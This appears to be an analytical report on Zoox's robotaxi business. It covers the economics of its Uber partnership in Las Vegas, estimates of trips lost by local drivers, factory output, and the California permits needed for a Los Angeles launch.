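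A larger fleet on Uber may also draw customers away from Zoox's own app. Someone who wants a Zoox now has a good reason to pay $18 on that app, because the chance of getting one for $15 on Uber is small. If Zoox had several hundred vehicles on Uber, the chance would be much better, and some of its regular customers would presumably switch. Zoox would lose $6 on each trip that moved to Uber. Uber's planned button for autonomous rides would make switching even easier.

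On the other hand, some Uber riders who first get a Zoox by chance may like it enough to install Zoox's app. These new customers are worth most to Zoox when it has empty vehicles to fill. As the fleet grows, the agreement with Uber should therefore become more valuable, and Zoox's own app should become more important as protection against relying too much on Uber.

### Platforms or developers?

Investors and analysts disagree about whether ride-hailing platforms or the companies that make robotaxis will have the advantage. Bloomberg News suggested in March that the Zoox deal could support Uber's claim to be the leading marketplace for robotaxis. But it also reported that Waymo's expansion had led some Wall Street analysts to question whether Uber would stay the market leader.

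Popa reported that Uber's shares fell by more than 4% in July when Waymo's plans for Austin and Atlanta became public. Those two cities are a small part of Uber's worldwide business, so investors probably worried less about losing rides there than about other developers doing the same.

Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, thinks Uber is best suited to partnerships in which it doesn't own the vehicles, such as its agreement with Zoox. But as Waymo enters more cities alone, Uber is more likely to have to finance robotaxis itself. It would then have to pay for vehicles that might sit empty, a risk that Zoox and Amazon carry in Las Vegas. Szumski considers Uber's shares fairly valued but rates the uncertainty "very high".

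Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, made the developers' case for serving riders directly in an interview summarized by Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Mawakana called booking through Uber a "crapshoot" because riders who want a Waymo can't be sure of getting one. Uber riders who want a Zoox can't be sure of getting one either. A company that has spent billions on a distinctive vehicle has good reason to want customers to ask for that vehicle by name, and it can keep the whole fare if it controls the whole service. Axios warned that the payoff for Zoox depends on building enough vehicles to spread the cost.

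Uber's best argument is that it also has human drivers. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said drivers would remain important because they can work when autonomous vehicles can't, according to TechSpot. They also help when demand suddenly rises. A company with only robotaxis must either buy enough for a busy Saturday night and leave many idle on Tuesday, or make its customers wait. Uber can keep a smaller fleet of robotaxis busy all week and use drivers for the remaining rides.

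Macdonald also said autonomous vehicles "have a trajectory" to becoming more profitable for Uber than rides with human drivers, which implies that they are not yet more profitable. Uber's profit margins are thin. Its adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization were 5% of gross bookings in the third quarter, which would be 75 cents on a $15 fare. If a developer with a popular robotaxi persuaded Uber to reduce its commission from 20% to 15%, Uber would lose the same 75 cents.

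Autonomous rides are still a tiny part of Uber's business. The company expected to have 700 autonomous vehicles on its platform by the end of 2026, Szumski reported, and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). If each of the 700 completed 24 trips a day, they would make about 1.5 million trips a quarter, or about 0.04% of the 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, that Uber handled in the third quarter. Losing any one partner would do Uber little harm for now, but that may change if robotaxis become much cheaper than drivers.

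Uber's and Waymo's lobbying suggests how each thinks it could lose. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that during a three-year pilot, human drivers provide at least 85% of the trips on any platform that offers robotaxis, according to IT之家. Uber could easily meet that requirement, but a company with only robotaxis could not. Waymo supported high license fees for new autonomous-vehicle operators, which an established company could pay more easily than a newcomer. Either rule would also hurt Zoox, which has no human drivers and is new to most cities.

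The outcome probably depends on how many companies can make a good robotaxi. If several can, Uber can use the competition among them to get better terms, and a developer that leaves will lose riders to those that stay. If Waymo remains far ahead, it will need Uber less, and Uber will have to rely on weaker suppliers or buy its own vehicles.

Robotaxi developers in Las Vegas differ in how much they rely on Uber. Motional relies on it entirely, Waymo has been charging for rides without it since September, and Zoox is trying both Uber and its own app. For now, Zoox seems to be in a fairly strong position with Uber because it has few vehicles to fill and can also use its own app to fill them. Its position will weaken if it builds hundreds of robotaxis before it has enough customers for them.

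## What robotaxis mean for Las Vegas drivers

Each ride Uber gives to a Zoox robotaxi may mean one fewer for a human driver. With 100 robotaxis in Clark County, drivers would probably lose about 2% of their trips. With the 1,000 that Uber's permit allows, they could lose from 5% to almost half. The range is wide mainly because Uber and Lyft don't publish how many rides they provide in the county.

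### Drivers and trips in Clark County

Clark County's taxis made 3,284,812 trips in the second quarter of 2026, or about 36,000 a day, according to the Nevada Taxicab Authority's *June 2026 Statistics* (2026). The county had 4,556 active taxi drivers and 3,100 cabs in service.

The counts of ride-hailing drivers are old and cover the whole state. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that 41,869 people drove for ride-hailing companies in Nevada in January 2019. A state commissioner told public radio station KNPR (2021) that the total fell to between 13,000 and 14,000 in the pandemic. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2022) wrote to the Legislature that the industry was "very close" to its earlier level by late 2022. Many drivers presumably work only a few hours a week, so even a current count would be a poor measure of how much work there is.

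The number of daily ride-hailing trips used here is a guess. Annual taxi trips fell from nearly 28 million in 2014, when Uber and Lyft arrived, to about 13 million in 2024, according to The Nevada Independent. That is a drop of about 41,000 trips a day, but ride-hailing surely also serves many residents who rarely took taxis, so the estimate below assumes 100,000 ride-hailing trips a day, with 50,000 and 200,000 as alternatives. Adding about 36,000 daily taxi trips brings the total to 136,000. This may count a few trips twice, because a pilot program described by the Nevada Taxicab Authority (2026) lets some taxis take bookings through ride-hailing technology.

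### Estimating the lost trips

If every robotaxi ride replaces a ride with a human driver, the share of trips that drivers lose is:

robotaxis × trips per robotaxi per day ÷ human-driven trips per day

The number of trips each robotaxi makes per day is also uncertain. Waymo keeps its fleet sizes secret (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so outsiders can't calculate its average. Zoox averaged roughly 24, based on its ridership, compared with about 12 for a Las Vegas cab. At the high end, researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley simulated 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco, or 40 each (Hubbard, 2026, *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*).

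| Trips per robotaxi per day | Ride-hailing trips per day | Share lost to 100 robotaxis | Share lost to 1,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100,000 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 12 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 40 | 100,000 | 2.9% | 29% |
| 24 | 50,000 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 24 | 200,000 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 12 | 200,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 40 | 50,000 | 4.7% | 47% |

Even the 100-vehicle column is too high for Zoox today. The company had 105 robotaxis across four cities in August, perhaps 50 of them in Las Vegas, so its share is probably closer to 1%.

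According to taxi data, the average active cab driver made about eight trips a day in the second quarter, counting days off. At that rate, 100 robotaxis making 2,400 trips a day would match about 300 cab drivers, and 1,000 robotaxis making 24,000 trips would match about 3,000. But ride-hailing drivers would take much of the loss, and a larger number of part-timers would each lose a little. Drivers who work the Strip would lose more than average because the robotaxis are concentrated there.

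The permits are a poor forecast of how many robotaxis will operate. They allow Uber, Waymo and Tesla to run a combined 7,000 in the county. At 24 trips a day each, those vehicles would make 168,000 daily trips, more than all the human-driven trips in the main estimate. The companies could not fill that many vehicles without much new demand.

### New riders and lower prices

Some robotaxi trips don't replace a trip with a human driver, since a tourist may take a Zoox for fun or instead of walking. If a quarter of the trips were new in this way, 1,000 robotaxis would displace 18,000 human-driven trips a day, and the share lost would be 13% instead of 18%.

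Lower prices could also attract riders, but drivers would earn less per trip. Suppose competition cut fares and drivers' pay per trip by 10%, and total trips rose by 10%, to about 150,000. If 1,000 robotaxis took 24,000 of those, drivers would have about 126,000 trips, 8% fewer than before. Because each trip would pay 10% less, their total pay would fall by 17%. Cab drivers might do worse, since the state fixes taxi fares and cabs couldn't cut their prices to compete.

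Robotaxis have not yet had much effect on fares. Uber charges no less for a Zoox than for a car with a driver. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a Waymo trip costs $19.69 on average, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to pricing data in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

### Drivers' pay where robotaxis are common

Robotaxis in some cities already have roughly the share of ride-hailing that 1,000 vehicles might give them in Las Vegas. The research firm YipitData estimates that they take 15% of ride-hailing bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). In September 2026, Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is more daily rides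 than all the taxis in Las Vegas provide.

The most detailed figures on drivers come from Gridwise, which makes an app that drivers use to track their earnings. Gridwise sells data but doesn't run robotaxis, and its users may not be typical drivers. It has compared robotaxi cities with the rest of the country three times.

The 2025 comparison, summarized in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, covered hourly pay in four cities. In January 2026, Gridwise Analytics (2026) added Atlanta and reported that drivers in robotaxi cities were completing fewer trips per hour. Hourly pay was falling in three of the five cities while rising nationwide. The newest edition, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, focuses on the fees Uber and Lyft keep.

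| Period | Measure | Robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | Down 3.8% in Phoenix, 4.7% in Los Angeles, 5.3% in Austin and 6.9% in San Francisco | Up 1.0% |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | Trips per hour | Down 5.32%, and nearly 10% in Los Angeles | Down 2.56% |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Platform's percentage of the fare | Down 17.6% | Up 6.9% |

The first two comparisons look bad for drivers, but the third is more mixed. In San Francisco, the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip while the median price stayed at $16.95, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. One explanation is that Uber and Lyft gave up part of their fee to keep drivers and riders from leaving while they competed with Waymo. But average quarterly earnings also rise if people drive longer hours or if the lowest earners quit. In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers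 have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also uses Gridwise data.

Gridwise says its latest analysis can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in a market. In its 2025 results, hourly pay fell more in Austin, where Waymo had opened to the public only that March, than in Phoenix, where it had operated for years. One would expect the reverse if robotaxis were the main cause. Gig workers' earnings also fell in 12 of 15 metropolitan areas that year, The Rideshare Guy reported, and not all of those areas had robotaxis.

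The evidence makes it plausible that drivers would lose work if robotaxis reached a share of around 15%, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much. There is very little evidence about a share of 1% or 2%, where any effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand.

Robotaxis are worse for drivers than Uber's arrival was in one respect, because they take away trips without offering anyone else a chance to drive. An Oxford study reported by Fortune (2017) found that Uber's arrival reduced the earnings of traditionally employed taxi drivers by up to 10%, but did little harm to the market for drivers as a whole. *Driving the Gig Economy* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper based on tax records, found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the trade when ride-hailing reached their city. It also found that ride-hailing was a much more attractive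 fallback than driving a taxi for people who had lost other jobs.

### What drivers and Uber want

When Zoox opened its service, The Nevada Independent reported that Arjun Lal, a Las Vegas driver and a leader of the Justice for App Workers coalition, objected that robotaxi revenue leaves the city for wherever the company is based, which for Zoox is Foster City, California. The point is fair, although Uber, based in San Francisco, already takes its fee out of Las Vegas. With robotaxis, the city also loses the driver's share of the fare, much of which drivers spend locally.

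Two days after Uber and Zoox announced their deal, Derek P (2026) asked city and state leaders to review the effects on workers and safety before robotaxis expanded, in *Robotaxis Partnering With Uber in Las Vegas This Summer*, a post that was part of the Keep Vegas Human petition. The taxi companies also protested to the state, but mainly about unequal rules.

Drivers have more immediate worries about fuel and pay. In June 2026, dozens of them asked the Nevada Transportation Authority for a fuel surcharge and a minimum rate per mile, according to Hoodline's *Vegas Rideshare Drivers Pack State Hearing* (2026). They said they filled up about four times a week at $75 each time, or about $300 a week, and that Uber had cut its minimum fare to about $4. Many full-time drivers probably spend more on fuel than they would lose to 100 robotaxis.

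Rideshare drivers in Atlanta want more data from the companies and are considering caps on the number of robotaxis, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). They say their income has fallen, but their union's only evidence is anecdotes and screenshots of earnings, and it concedes that higher costs could be part of the reason.

In Atlanta, Uber responded by favoring a managed system with both human drivers and robotaxis, with support for drivers during the transition. *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, has also said robotaxis should spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, to avoid a backlash. In the same week, he said Uber expected to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years.

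These statements come from a company that needs drivers to stay while it invests in their replacement, but independent research partly supports the company's claims. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) describes a University of Maryland study that found platforms with human drivers are still more profitable and adaptable than companies that run only robotaxis. Other research, summarized by UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that adding robotaxis to a ride-hailing fleet need not hurt drivers and might help them, depending on how the platform assigns rides.

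Uber decides whether a robotaxi or a human driver gets each trip, so a promise to keep human drivers does not guarantee their incomes. Uber could run robotaxis all day and use drivers mainly for Saturday nights and trips outside the service area, which would leave drivers with fewer hours.

### The jobs robotaxis create

Leah Kaplan, a George Washington University researcher quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), says removing the driver splits the job into remote operation, customer support, maintenance and incident response. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to Landymore (2026) in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*.

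Depot work is the most promising source of robotaxi jobs for Las Vegas, because someone nearby has to clean, charge and repair the vehicles. Zoox builds its robotaxis in California, and its remote staff can work anywhere in the United States. Zoox runs its own depots, so the depot jobs would be with Zoox rather than Uber.

Teleguidance probably won't employ many people. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides, Hubbard reported. At that rate, 1,000 robotaxis making 24,000 trips a day would need help 960 times. If each case took five minutes, that would be 80 hours of work, or ten eight-hour shifts. Staffing would have to be several times higher so that stuck vehicles don't wait for someone to become free, and Zoox may need more help than Waymo, but the total would still be tens of people on a given day.

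Zoox doesn't seem to have published how many people its Las Vegas operation employs, and there is little experience elsewhere to draw on. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing only about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025. But to replace 3,000 cab-driving jobs, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would have to employ three people per vehicle. That seems unlikely, because saving on labor is much of the reason to build a robotaxi.

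### How an effect would show up

There is no public data yet on how robotaxis have affected ride-hailing drivers' pay, hours or trips in Las Vegas. Taxi records provide a baseline from before Zoox charged fares, and they show no clear harm. Taxi trips rose 3.8% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to the Nevada Taxicab Authority's *March 2026 Statistics* (2026), then fell 1.7% in the second. Active drivers fell 4.2% that quarter, so each averaged slightly more trips.

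Changes in tourism can easily hide or imitate any effect of robotaxis on taxi demand. Taxi trips fell about 4%, from 13.44 million in 2024 to 12.86 million in 2025, according to the Nevada Taxicab Authority's *December 2025 Statistics*. The monthly figures in Travel Nevada's *Discover the Facts 2026 Q1* (2026) add up to a 6.5% fall in visitors to the state over the same period. The fall in visitors explains the drop in taxi trips much better than Zoox does, since Zoox's public service opened only in September 2025, with five stops.

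Taxi trips per visitor are therefore a more useful measure than total taxi trips. Clark County had about 32 taxi trips per 100 visitors in the first quarter of 2025 and 33 in the first quarter of 2026. A steady fall as the robotaxi fleet grows would be a warning sign for taxi drivers, though riders could be switching to human Uber drivers rather than robotaxis.

The best test would compare ride-hailing drivers' hourly pay inside the robotaxi service area with pay in the suburbs, before and after November 16. Uber and Lyft have the records to make this comparison now. If pay fell by 6% on the Strip but only 2% in the suburbs, robotaxis might account for about four percentage points of the drop on the Strip. That estimate would be too low if Strip drivers moved to the suburbs and increased the competition there.

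The state will soon have some of the figures too. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Accounts of business transactions maintained by companies* (2022) requires Uber and Lyft to report on their Nevada business every May 15. The Nevada Administrative Code's *Submission and confidentiality of annual report* requires robotaxi companies to report their number of trips by the same date. The first robotaxi reports to include paid Zoox rides are due in May 2027, but the public may not see them because the same rule has confidentiality provisions. Publishing only the yearly totals for robotaxis and for human drivers would replace the biggest guess in the estimate above.

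## Building enough cars and expanding to Los Angeles

The number of robotaxis Zoox can build limits how many rides it can provide through Uber. If each of the 105 robotaxis it had in July made 24 trips a day, the fleet would provide about 2,500 trips. Uber handles around 45 million trips a day worldwide, including deliveries, so Zoox would supply less than 0.01% of them even if it gave Uber every ride. At the same rate, 5,000 robotaxis, the most the federal exemption allows before it expires in July 2028, would provide 120,000 trips a day, or about 0.3% of Uber's total. That many trips in a handful of cities could still change waiting times and drivers' pay there.

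### The factory in Hayward

Zoox builds its robotaxis on a 21-station line in a former bus factory in Hayward, California. In June 2025 it was making one a day and hoped to reach three an hour in 2026 and 10,000 a year by 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Ramps Up Zoox Robotaxi Factory*. The yearly target assumes two eight-hour shifts a day, according to Altoona Mirror's *Amazon aims to produce 10K robotaxis annually in factory* (2025). The two targets are consistent, since a factory making three vehicles an hour for 16 hours a day would make 10,000 in about 208 working days.

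Zoox has fallen far short of both targets. At one robotaxi every working day from June 2025, it would have built about 300 by August 2026, but Axios reported that month that Zoox had built a little more than 100 in total. Its fleet grew from about 50 in September 2025 to 105 in July 2026, an increase of slightly more than one a week.

Zoox had good reasons to go slowly. It could not yet charge for rides, an exemption under the old rules would not have covered vehicles it had already built, and it was about to change the design. In June 2026 it unveiled the version it intends to mass-produce, which keeps the four facing seats and has a lighter interior where riders can more easily spot a forgotten phone. *Zoox unveils production-ready robotaxi for U.S. expansion* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that the reflectors change position and color when the vehicle switches direction. These changes are modest,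 so they shouldn't make the vehicle much harder to build.

Zoox said at the time that it could now produce up to 100 vehicles a week, The Next Web (2026) reported. It did not say how many it would add to the fleet, according to Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*, and it doesn't seem to have published a production rate since. By August, its target of 10,000 vehicles a year no longer had a date, and Axios wrote only that Zoox hoped to get there "someday".

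If Zoox built 100 robotaxis a week, it would reach its federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year in 25 weeks. The plant's planned capacity of 10,000 a year is four times that limit, so Zoox can't use most of it unless NHTSA rewrites the standards that the vehicle fails. At the pace of the past year, though, Zoox would need about 37 years to reach 2,500 robotaxis.

### Paying for the fleet

Levinson, Zoox's co-founder, told Axios that the company would spend "double-digit billions" to scale up its technology. That means at least $10 billion, but Levinson did not say over how many years.

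Zoox needs a big fleet to justify that much money. At an assumed $15 a ride and 24 rides a day, a robotaxi would bring in roughly $131,000 a year. A fleet of 5,000 would take about 15 years to bring in $10 billion, and a fleet of 10,000 would take almost eight. Recovering the money would take longer, because these estimates exclude operating costs and any commission to Uber.

In December 2025 Levinson said Zoox's revenue would not be meaningful to Amazon for at least several more years (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*). He expects each robotaxi eventually to earn "quite a bit more" than it costs to run. Meanwhile, Zoox has to compete for money with Amazon's heavy spending on AI data centers and chips.

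### Six cities and about 100 robotaxis

The number of vehicles Zoox needs is the number of daily trips it wants to provide, divided by the trips each vehicle makes. The table uses the same range of 12 to 40 trips per vehicle as the estimates for Las Vegas drivers:

| Trips per day, all cities | Vehicles at 12 trips each | At 24 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 210 | 105 | 65 |
| 12,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
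| 51,000 (Waymo in California, September 2026) | 4,300 | 2,100 | 1,300 |
| 71,000 (Waymo in 11 cities) | 5,900 | 3,000 | 1,800 |

The middle figure of 24 trips a day assumes that Zoox trips carry an average of two people. In June 2026, Zoox's trips in California carried an average of 1.2, according to state filings collected by Platform Aeronaut. If the average were 1.2 everywhere, each robotaxi would be making about 40 trips a day. Tourists in Las Vegas probably travel in larger groups, so the overall average may be between 1.2 and two people per trip.

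In March, Zoox was running its robotaxi only in the San Francisco area and Las Vegas, according to a press kit from Zoox (2026). It has since added Austin, Miami, Atlanta and Los Angeles. If about 50 of its 105 robotaxis are in Las Vegas, the other five areas have an average of about 11 each. Providing 2,000 trips a day in each of the six areas would take 500 robotaxis, each making 24 trips a day. Zoox would need six years to build the additional 395 at its recent pace, or about four weeks at 100 a week.

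Until production speeds up, every robotaxi Zoox sends to Los Angeles is one that another city doesn't get. The financial case for keeping vehicles is strongest in Las Vegas, the only place where Zoox collects fares. Zoox would give up about $360 a day for each robotaxi it moved out of the city, on the assumptions above. Demand is growing in San Francisco. Zoox's trips in California rose from 5,476 in January to 13,386 in June (about 450 a day), and presumably almost all were in the Bay Area. The case for keeping vehicles in Austin and Miami is weaker for now, but Zoox can't build a business in those cities without leaving some there.

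Zoox's tests in Houston and San Diego, its newest test cities, don't use up any robotaxis yet. They began in September with Toyota Highlanders (Herger, 2026, *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego*).

### The first rides in Los Angeles

Zoox has tested its retrofitted cars in Los Angeles since spring 2025. In late November 2026 it began running the robotaxi itself in neighboring Santa Monica, giving rides to employees and their families and friends. According to *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026), the company plans to open a waitlist in 2027 and then start Zoox Explorers, its program for early riders. Commercial service is due to follow that year, with rides on Uber planned by mid-2027.

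San Francisco is a discouraging precedent. Zoox began offering free rides there in late 2025, and Levinson expected to charge for rides in the Bay Area during 2026. The rides were still free in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026), and in late November Hall still described the service as an early rider program.

### California's permits

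Two state agencies have to approve a paid robotaxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Each agency issues separate permits for testing and for "deployment", meaning regular commercial use.

| Permit for driverless vehicles | What it allows | Does Zoox hold it? |
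|---|---|---|
| DMV testing | Test drives with no person at the controls | Yes, since 2020 |
| CPUC pilot | Free rides for passengers in test vehicles | Yes |
| DMV deployment | Driving as part of a commercial service | Not as of July 2026 |
| CPUC deployment | Paid rides, including rides shared by strangers | Not as of July 2026 |

Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (2020) reports that Zoox received its driverless testing permit. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Zoox still needed deployment permits from both the DMV and the CPUC. Zoox must get the DMV's permit before the CPUC will issue its own, as Traffic Technology Today explained when the commission created its program.

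Zoox's pilot permit, CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2025), prohibits "any monetary compensation" for rides in test vehicles. Uber could perhaps offer free Zoox rides in Los Angeles under this permit, but it would be giving away trips it could otherwise sell. The permit also exempts Zoox from some inspection and registration rules, partly because its robotaxi lacks equipment that inspectors normally check. Those exemptions apply only to the pilot program, so Zoox will probably need new ones before it can charge for rides.

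The DMV's approval will probably be the harder one to get. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment, and must submit a safety case, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Zoox should meet the mileage requirement easily, since its vehicles drove about 76,000 miles for its California passenger service in June alone, and nearly all of its trips that spring seem to have been driverless.

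The safety case is a more serious test. The California DMV will review it and may consult outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Neither NHTSA nor Nevada had to judge the software, so the DMV may be the first regulator to examine the results that Zoox left out when it published its method. If those results are as good as Zoox believes, the review could improve the company's reputation more than the federal exemption did.

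The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds. Its new rules let local emergency officials declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes. This rule is especially relevant to Zoox, whose robotaxi drove into a fire scene in June.

The CPUC's requirements may change before Zoox gets its permit. The *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a CPUC commissioner proposed in September, would set new rules for robotaxi passenger service.

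### A harder city than Las Vegas

The Strip suits a small fleet because many visitors want short trips between the same few places. Los Angeles is much more spread out. Santa Monica is about 15 miles from downtown, and the trip would take 45 minutes at an average of 20 mph on ordinary streets. Zoox's average trip in California in June was about 2.5 miles.

A long trip earns a higher fare, but it occupies the vehicle for longer and may leave it far from the next customer. Zoox already has some trouble with this in California, where its vehicles drove an average of 0.8 miles to pick up each passenger in January and 1.6 miles in June. In June, they had no passenger for more than half of their miles. The problem would be worse if Zoox spread a dozen robotaxis across Los Angeles, so it will probably stay in and around Santa Monica at first.

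Most ordinary streets in Los Angeles have speed limits of 45 mph or less, which is the federal limit for Zoox's paid service. Freeways have higher limits, and many cross-city trips are too slow to be attractive without them. Waymo normally has an advantage because it can use freeways, but on November 17 it announced that the California DMV had ordered it off them after problems in construction zones on Highway 101 (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*, 2026). The DMV called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). The order helps Zoox a little while it lasts, but it also shows how quickly the DMV will restrict even the largest company.

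Waymo is far more established in Los Angeles than in Las Vegas, where it began charging only in September 2026. It started its Los Angeles service in October 2023 and opened it to everyone in the service area in November 2024. In August 2026 it won approval to expand further across the region (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Free rides in Zoox's unusual vehicle will still attract people, but paying customers in Los Angeles can already compare it with Waymo.

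Local politics are also rougher in the Los Angeles area than in Nevada, which keeps local governments out of robotaxi regulation almost entirely. Santa Monica has fought Waymo over two charging lots where neighbors complained about beeping, glare and cars queuing in alleys. The city council declared the lots' overnight operation a public nuisance in November 2025, and Waymo and the city then sued each other. A judge barred overnight operations in July 2026, but an appeals court put that order on hold in September, Hall reported.

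Zoox runs its own depots, so it will need somewhere to charge and clean its vehicles without provoking the same dispute. It has started on better terms with Santa Monica, whose city manager, Oliver Chi, praised its "measured, collaborative approach", though that approach is easier to maintain with a few vehicles than with hundreds.

### Will Zoox make the date?

In Las Vegas, Zoox gave its first ride on Uber 14 weeks after its first paid ride. If Los Angeles takes as long, Zoox would have to start charging riders there by late March 2027 to be on Uber by the end of June. It might need less time because the two companies have already connected their apps, but it would still need both deployment permits by the spring.

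A late DMV permit is the most likely reason the Los Angeles launch would miss mid-2027, since it would also delay the CPUC's approval. A serious crash could also delay the launch, because a state suspension could last much longer than Zoox's past pauses, which lasted days or weeks. A shortage of vehicles probably would not delay it, because the companies could launch with a dozen robotaxis, though very few people in Los Angeles would then be able to get a ride.

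Zoox's record makes the date look optimistic. It expected to charge in Las Vegas in early 2026 and began in August, and the Uber launch there came about eight weeks late. Late 2027 seems more likely for Los Angeles. These public records should show a delay before the companies announce one:

- **The DMV's permit lists.** If Zoox has no deployment permit by the end of March, mid-2027 is in serious doubt. The DMV's approvals also name the vehicle models and cities they cover, so a permit for San Francisco alone would not be enough.
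- **The CPUC's permit list.** CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* separates pilot permits from deployment permits, but the page can be out of date, so it is worth opening the permit itself.
- **Zoox's quarterly reports to the CPUC.** The company filed the last two about a month after the quarter ended, so the next is due around the start of February. The reports break trips down by census tract, which should show whether the Los Angeles service is growing, unless Zoox has that part redacted.
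- **NHTSA's recalls and Operational Authorization.** A new recall could slow the DMV's review. The authorization also has to allow paid service in Los Angeles, and NHTSA has promised to publish its letters changing such terms.
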